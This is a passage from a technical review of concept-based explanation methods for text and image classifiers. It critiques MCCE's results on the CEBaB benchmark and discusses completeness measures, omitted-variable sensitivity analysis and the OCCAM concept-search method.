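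The standard deviations for these three methods lie between 0.02 and 0.05, so most of the gaps between MCCE and the CPM are within them. These deviations measure how much the error varies with the choice of withheld concepts, not how much it would vary with retraining.

The best evidence for MCCE is that it beats the CPM on cosine distance when two concepts are withheld, by 0.04 for BERT and RoBERTa and 0.05 for Llama 3. A gap of this size on all three classifiers is probably not chance, although the three tests use the same reviews and edits. If the gap is real, MCCE predicts the direction of effects slightly better than the CPM. On L2 distance, which also takes the size of effects into account, the two methods differ by at most 0.01 in the same condition.

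The CPM's cosine distance for BERT rises from 0.56 with one concept withheld to 0.60 with two. Gao and Chen treat this as a weakness in handling unobserved concepts. The CPM may instead have had too little training data, because edits of a concept cannot be used as training pairs without labels for that concept. In Abraham and colleagues' count, 36% of edit pairs involve food and 27% involve service, so withholding both would remove nearly two thirds of the pairs. MCCE loses label columns in this situation but keeps all its texts.

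The comparison also lacks a condition with all four labels available. Including one would show how much of each method's error comes from missing labels. If MCCE beat the S-Learner by a similar margin with every label present, its advantage would have to come mainly from its better fit. The S-Learner's L2 error for BERT is 0.11 higher than MCCE's with one concept withheld and 0.27 higher with two. The gap could widen because pseudo-concepts remove a bias that grows as more concepts are withheld, or because a regression on fewer labels predicts the ratings worse.

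There may have been little omitted-variable bias to remove, because edited texts in the training data weaken the correlation between concepts. Gao and Chen don't report how strongly the withheld concepts correlated with the others, so readers cannot estimate the bias.

### Problems with the published figures

The errors are much larger than in earlier work on the same benchmark. For BERT, the original CPM had an L2 error of 0.45 with all four labels, while Gao and Chen's CPM has an error of 0.98 with one label withheld. Missing labels can't be the main reason, because label matching's error for BERT is also much higher, at 1.52 compared with 0.81 in Abraham and colleagues' results.

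An average error of 1.52 is impossible if N returns probabilities. For label matching, N(x) cancels out, so the error is the distance between N's outputs on two texts, and two lists of probabilities can be at most 1.41 apart. The RoBERTa figure of 1.48 is also too high. Gao and Chen must have either used outputs on another scale, such as N's raw scores, or calculated the distance differently. Comparisons within their table may still be valid, but we can't tell from the L2 errors how MCCE would score on the usual scale.

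The cosine distances are hard to interpret for the same reason. For BERT, MCCE's distances of 0.56 and 0.57 are worse than the 0.53 that Wu and colleagues obtained with a random review. The scales may differ, so this does not show that MCCE is worse than a random review, and Gao and Chen did not include that baseline.

Some of the figures for Llama 3 appear to be copying errors. With one concept withheld, the cosine distances of label matching, the S-Learner and the CPM are 0.72, 0.60 and 0.57, with standard deviations of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03. All six numbers match RoBERTa's. If they were correct, these three methods would have done worse for Llama 3 when they had more labels, which happens nowhere else in the cosine results. Only MCCE's figure differs between the two classifiers, so its largest cosine advantage over the CPM, 0.51 against 0.57, is based on a CPM figure that is probably wrong.

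Gao and Chen's CPM may have been weaker than the original. They describe a language model with the same architecture as N, but don't mention using the imitation loss or starting from N's weights. If they left out both, their proxy had to learn to rate restaurants and to respond to interventions at the same time.

The size of the CPM's lead over the S-Learner fits this suspicion. In Wu and colleagues' results for BERT with human edits, the CPM's L2 error was 38% below the S-Learner's. In Gao and Chen's results with one concept withheld, it was only 11% below, even though subtracting N(x) put their S-Learner at an additional disadvantage. MCCE's most impressive result is that it matches a CPM without using any edited reviews, but how impressive that is depends on how good the CPM was.

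Gao and Chen found that the number of pseudo-concepts should be about equal to the number of label columns or slightly larger, but they have no theoretical reason for this. If they found it by comparing errors on CEBaB's edits, then counterfactual pairs did influence the method, though not its fitting. A user without such pairs would have to trust that the same rule works on other data.

They acknowledge that using only one dataset, with four labelled concepts, is a limitation, and say that no other public dataset had the counterfactuals needed for a test. LIBERTy has since added three such datasets, and their training texts keep the correlations that make withholding a label matter.

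### What an encoding would have to leave out

A more informative comparison could reuse Gao and Chen's data and score both methods after subtracting each model's own prediction for the original review. The theorem implies that, with least squares and fixed pseudo-concepts, MCCE and the S-Learner would then have exactly the same error. Any difference would have to come from a departure from the published equations, such as logistic regression or recomputed pseudo-concepts.

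Using the text to replace missing labels could still work with a different encoding. The table of encoders shows that this encoding should include everything about service, even the part that correlates with food, and nothing the diner wrote about the food. MCCE's second step instead removes whatever the food label can predict. This takes out the part of service that correlates with food and can leave in details of the meal that a three-valued label doesn't capture.

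One could instead delete the passages about food from each review, encode the rest, and run an ordinary regression on the food label and the encoding. In the toy example this gives the correct effect of 4, because the rest of the review still shows how good the service was. But in real reviews, a sentence such as "We loved our afternoon" partly reflects the food. Leaving it in would hold some of the food's effect constant and make the estimate too small, but deleting it could remove the only sign that the service was good.

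## Checking whether a concept list is complete enough

MCCE does not correct the distortion that missing labels cause, so anyone with an incomplete concept list still has to judge how far to trust it. They can measure how well the labelled concepts predict N's output, calculate how strong a missing concept would have to be to overturn an estimate, or edit inputs and run N on them to find out what the list lacks.

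### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score, which ConceptSHAP then divides among the concepts. The idea is that a complete list should be enough to classify inputs as accurately as N does:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of N − accuracy of guessing).

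Here a concept is a direction in one of N's hidden layers, and its score for a passage measures how far the passage's representation in that layer points in that direction. A small network learns to reconstruct the representation from these scores, and N's remaining layers make a prediction from the result. The method therefore requires access to N's internals.

For a classifier of IMDB film reviews with an accuracy of 0.9, a search for four concepts that would maximize the completeness score reached 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, that score means the four concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 0.89.

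Because the score uses the true categories, a list can score 1 even if the predictions made from it and N's predictions are wrong on different reviews. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the predictions with N's own outputs. Its completeness error is the smallest root-mean-square difference between N's output and any function of the concepts.

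Neither measure guarantees correct effects. Suppose only food is labeled in the toy classifier, 2 × food + 1 × service, and N classifies a review as positive when its score is above zero. Service never changes the score's sign, so food alone predicts N's category for every review. The true effect of food is 4.

| Reviews in which food and service agree | Completeness score | Completeness error | Estimated effect of food |
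|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.87 | 5 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.44 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The concept list scores best on the stricter measure in the last row, where the estimate is worst. The fit of a regression likewise improves when the labels it includes also predict the missing one.

A low score doesn't prove that an estimate is bad, either. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are present. If all the concepts but one are labelled, the labels predict the output no better than chance, so the completeness score is 0. Changing a labelled concept raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half, so its average effect is zero. A regression on the labels would estimate this average correctly but miss the effect on every individual input.

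The IMDB results also show that a concept with a larger share of the completeness score can have a smaller effect on the prediction. One concept covered harsh criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another covered milder complaints. Their ConceptSHAP scores were 0.280 and 0.306. Yeh and colleagues then tested each concept separately by adding five passages typical of it to every test review. The average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with the harsh passages, but only to 0.364 with the milder ones. They suspect the milder concept has the larger share because it identifies weakly negative reviews that the other concept misses.

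A large completeness error is still a warning that N responds to something outside the list. With human labels, one can estimate this error without access to N's internals by training a flexible model to predict N's outputs from the labels. Reading the reviews with the largest prediction errors can then help identify missing concepts. If many of those reviews complain about prices, the list probably needs a concept for price.

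### How strong a missing concept would have to be

Sensitivity analysis estimates how much a concept that may be missing from the list could affect a conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, illustrate it with a study of whether being injured in an attack changed people's attitudes to peace in Darfur. The regression controls for village and gender, but people near the centre of a village might have been injured more often and also held different attitudes. Cinelli and Hazlett calculate how strongly living in the centre would have to be related to both injury and attitudes to change the conclusion.

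Suppose a regression on food labels gives a coefficient of 2.5. The omitted-variable formula implies that the true coefficient can be zero only if b × d = 2.5, where b is N's weight on the missing concept and d is how much that concept changes with food. If both concepts are +1 or −1 equally often, d equals their correlation. A true coefficient of zero would then require a weight of 5 if the correlation were 0.5, and a weight of 2.5 even if the correlation were perfect.

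The fit of the regression narrows this further. In the toy data with 75% agreement, the variance in N's scores that food leaves unexplained is only 0.75. A missing concept would contribute at least b² × (1 − d²) to that variance, which is b² − 6.25 when b × d = 2.5. This can't exceed 0.75, so b can be at most 2.65 and d must be at least 0.94. To explain away the whole coefficient, the missing concept would therefore have to agree with food in about 97% of the reviews, which few concepts other than the food itself would do.

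The conclusion that better food raises the score is therefore safe, but its size is not. Cinelli and Hazlett express the bias in terms of two shares of variance:

size of bias = √( R²_N × R²_L ÷ (1 − R²_L) ) × (spread of N's unexplained score ÷ spread of the labelled concept).

The missing concept explains a share R²_L of the labelled concept's variance and a share R²_N of N's unexplained variance. "Spread" means standard deviation. If there are other labelled concepts, the calculation first removes what they explain.

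A user who thinks the missing concept has a correlation of at most 0.5 with food would set R²_L to 0.25. In the worst case, R²_N is 1. The bias is then √(0.25 ÷ 0.75) × 0.87 = 0.5 in either direction, so the coefficient lies between 2 and 3, and the effect of food between 4 and 6. The true effect, 4, is at the edge of this range because service, the missing concept, explains all the variation that food does not.

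Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting a robustness value, which is how large a missing concept's two shares would have to be, if they were equal, to explain away the estimate. It is 0.90 here, but it would be 0.62 if food explained only half of the variance in N's scores. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that a concept with one share below the robustness value can explain away the estimate only if its other share is above it. Standard regression output contains everything needed to calculate the robustness value, and Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett (2024) provide the R package *sensemakr* for this.

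The hard part is choosing plausible strengths for the missing concept. One option is to suppose that it is as strong as a labelled concept, such as ambiance. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal versions of this comparison can mislead, because the missing concept also distorts the figures for the labelled one, and they derive formal bounds to replace them. According to *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022), earlier methods can also give wrong answers about robustness when the observed variables correlate with the missing ones, as ambiance probably does with price. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that someone still has to judge how large a bias is plausible.

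### Sensitivity analysis for text

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) applies this approach to texts and their readers. It defines the isolated effect of a property, such as humour, as the average change in readers' responses when the property changes while the distribution of the rest of the text stays the same. For a concept in a restaurant review, this is the average effect of an ideal edit.

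Their estimator needs a numerical summary of the rest of the text. One model predicts the response from the property and the summary. Another predicts from the summary how likely the property is, and the estimator gives more weight to texts in which the property is unexpected, such as praise for the food in an otherwise hostile review. With a summary that leaves out nothing relevant, the estimate is unbiased if either model is correct. Since real summaries lose information, Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error:

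|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

σ is the typical error of the response model, and ν is the typical size of the weights. The user chooses C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the lost information would have improved the response model and the weights.

A more detailed summary usually reduces σ but can increase ν. If the summary nearly reveals whether the text praises the food, few comparable texts lack such praise, and some weights become very large. MCCE's encodings have a related problem when they contain what the diner wrote about the food.

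In the toy example with 75% agreement and no summary, σ² is 0.75, ν² is 4 and the estimated effect of food is 5. If the lost information is service, C_Y is 1 and C_D is 0.58, so the effect lies between 4 and 6, the same range as before.

Lin and colleagues first tested the estimator on Amazon reviews with artificial counts of "helpful" votes. They computed these counts from ten categories of words so that they knew the true effects. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time while giving the estimator between two and nine of the others. As they added categories, the estimates moved closer to the true effects and the robustness values rose.

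The second test compared estimates from Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, with the result of a clinical trial. For every text summary tested, the 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. The researchers then masked drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts, and measured how much explanatory power this removed from one of the two summaries with the highest robustness values. Even if the original summary had missed that much information, the lower bound would still have been above zero. But this bound ignores sampling error, which alone was large enough to make the sign uncertain.

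The method suits classifiers well because, when N replaces the readers, only the text can affect the response and there is no variation between readers. However, the bound applies to average effects, so it doesn't limit the error on a single review, which is what the ICaCE-Error measures.

### Searching for missing concepts

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, look for concepts by experimenting on the classifier. Their method explains image classifiers and needs only N's outputs:

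1. Gemma 3, a language model that can process images, lists the concepts it finds in a photograph, without a fixed vocabulary.
2. SAM 3, a segmentation model, marks the pixels that belong to each concept. OCCAM drops any concept that SAM 3 cannot locate.
3. LaMa, an inpainting model, fills in the marked area.
4. N processes the edited photograph, and OCCAM records how much its confidence in the original prediction falls.

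OCCAM combines the results from many images in a database, so a user can look up which concepts matter most for a category. If a concept has a large average drop but is not on the user's list, it is a candidate for labelling.

On 15,380 images from the Broden dataset, removing a concept with OCCAM lowered the confidence of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, by 47% on average, compared with 44% for CE-FAM, an earlier method that requires access to the classifier's internals. The largest drop per image averaged 94% for OCCAM and 84% for CE-FAM. OCCAM also found usable concepts in 99.6% of images, while CE-FAM found them in 82.0%. Results for two other classifiers were similar.

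A method that removes larger areas scores better on these percentages. In a published explanation of the category "macaw", the concepts with the largest drops include "parrot", "tropical bird" and "macaw", while "beak" and "eye" have small ones. Removing the parrot removes the object that N has to classify, so a large drop is expected. A comparison with random areas of the same size would show how large a drop any deletion of that size causes, but the main results don't include one.

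Removing an object may also change the rest of the image. Russo and colleagues checked for visual artefacts with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. The distances between original and edited images were small, at 0.76 for Broden and 1.20 for a second dataset, ImageNet-S. They conclude that the drops in confidence were caused by removing the concepts rather than by artefacts.

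That conclusion is too strong, because two sets of images can be similar overall even if individual edits change something that matters to N. LaMa fills the gap where an object was removed, and N may respond to the filling. Objects also overlap, so removing a rider may also remove part of the bicycle but leave the rider's shadow. A concept's score therefore measures the effect of replacing an area of the image, which may differ from the effect of the concept.

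OCCAM can miss concepts as well. Gemma 3 lists what it finds in the image without any information about what N responds to, so it may omit a faint watermark that N relies on. Removing one concept at a time also misses concepts when either of two is enough for N to recognise the object. For example, if N can recognise a bicycle from either its wheels or its handlebars, removing only one of them may not change N's output.

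The same procedure should be easier to check on text. A language model could list the topics of a review and delete the passages about each one, much as *Walk the Talk?* removes concepts from exam questions. The rest of the review would stay word for word the same. To test whether N is only responding to the change in length, one could delete neutral sentences of similar length.

### Concepts with a name but no labels

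A search like this produces concepts that have a name but no labels. In the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, the causal model includes every concept with a known meaning, observed or not, and leaves out only unknown content. Price would therefore become a variable in the graph, with an arrow to or from any concept it is causally linked to.

When the data do not determine the causal model's equations, the framework can give the range of answers that fit the data and the graph. In one example, a classifier rated a woman in a photograph as young, and the researchers asked how likely it would be to rate her as old if she were old. The probability was 0.121 with the equations they chose, between 0.121 and 0.138 across all compatible equations, and 0 if the concepts did not influence one another.

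All the concepts in this example had labels, so it doesn't show how wide the range would be with an unlabelled one. The range also depends on the graph being right, and a language model chose the directions of its arrows. The framework requires the content outside the model to be independent of the concepts, but the researchers represented that content with the whole photograph, which shows the concepts. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge this and assume instead that the edits fully replace the old concept values.

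They also advise against choosing concepts based on what should influence the classifier, since such a list could hide unwanted behaviour. For example, a list for a CV classifier that contains only skills and experience cannot reveal whether the classifier responds to gender.

### Applying these checks to a causal proxy model

All three checks can help to assess a trained CPM today, though sensitivity analysis does so only indirectly.

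| Check | Data needed | What a user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | concept labels and N's outputs for the same reviews | whether N responds to content that the labels miss |
| Sensitivity analysis | the same, plus a summary of each text and assumed strengths for the missing concept | a range for N's average effect, to compare with the CPM's average |
| Search by editing | unlabelled reviews, access to N and a language model | which unlabelled content changes N's output |

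A completeness check should use the human labels, not the CPM's internal slices. In the GPT-2 version, everything that affects the rating passes through the slices, so the slices would be perfectly complete with respect to the proxy's output even if one of them also carried information about price. Kůr and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantees concern the recovery of outputs and that the meaning of the concepts needs to be evaluated separately.

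Cinelli and Hazlett's formula applies to regression coefficients, so it can't be used on a CPM, which has none. If the CPM was trained on sampled pairs, a user could instead run Lin and colleagues' estimator on N's outputs and check whether the CPM's average effect falls within the bounds. If it was trained on human edits, the editors may have accidentally changed the missing concept too. Suppose the CPM's average effect for food is 5, and the missing concept takes the values −1 (bad) and +1 (good). Even if editors changed that concept from bad to good in every pair, N's weight on it would have to be at least 2.5 to account for the whole effect.

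Searching by editing gives the most direct evidence, and it can replace some of the guesses in a sensitivity analysis. In the toy example, the user could find that b is 1 by editing the service, and that d is 0.5 by labelling a sample of reviews for service. Subtracting the bias of 0.5 from the estimated coefficient of 2.5 would then give the correct value, 2. But a language model that can edit the service can usually edit the food too, which would let the user measure the effect of food directly.
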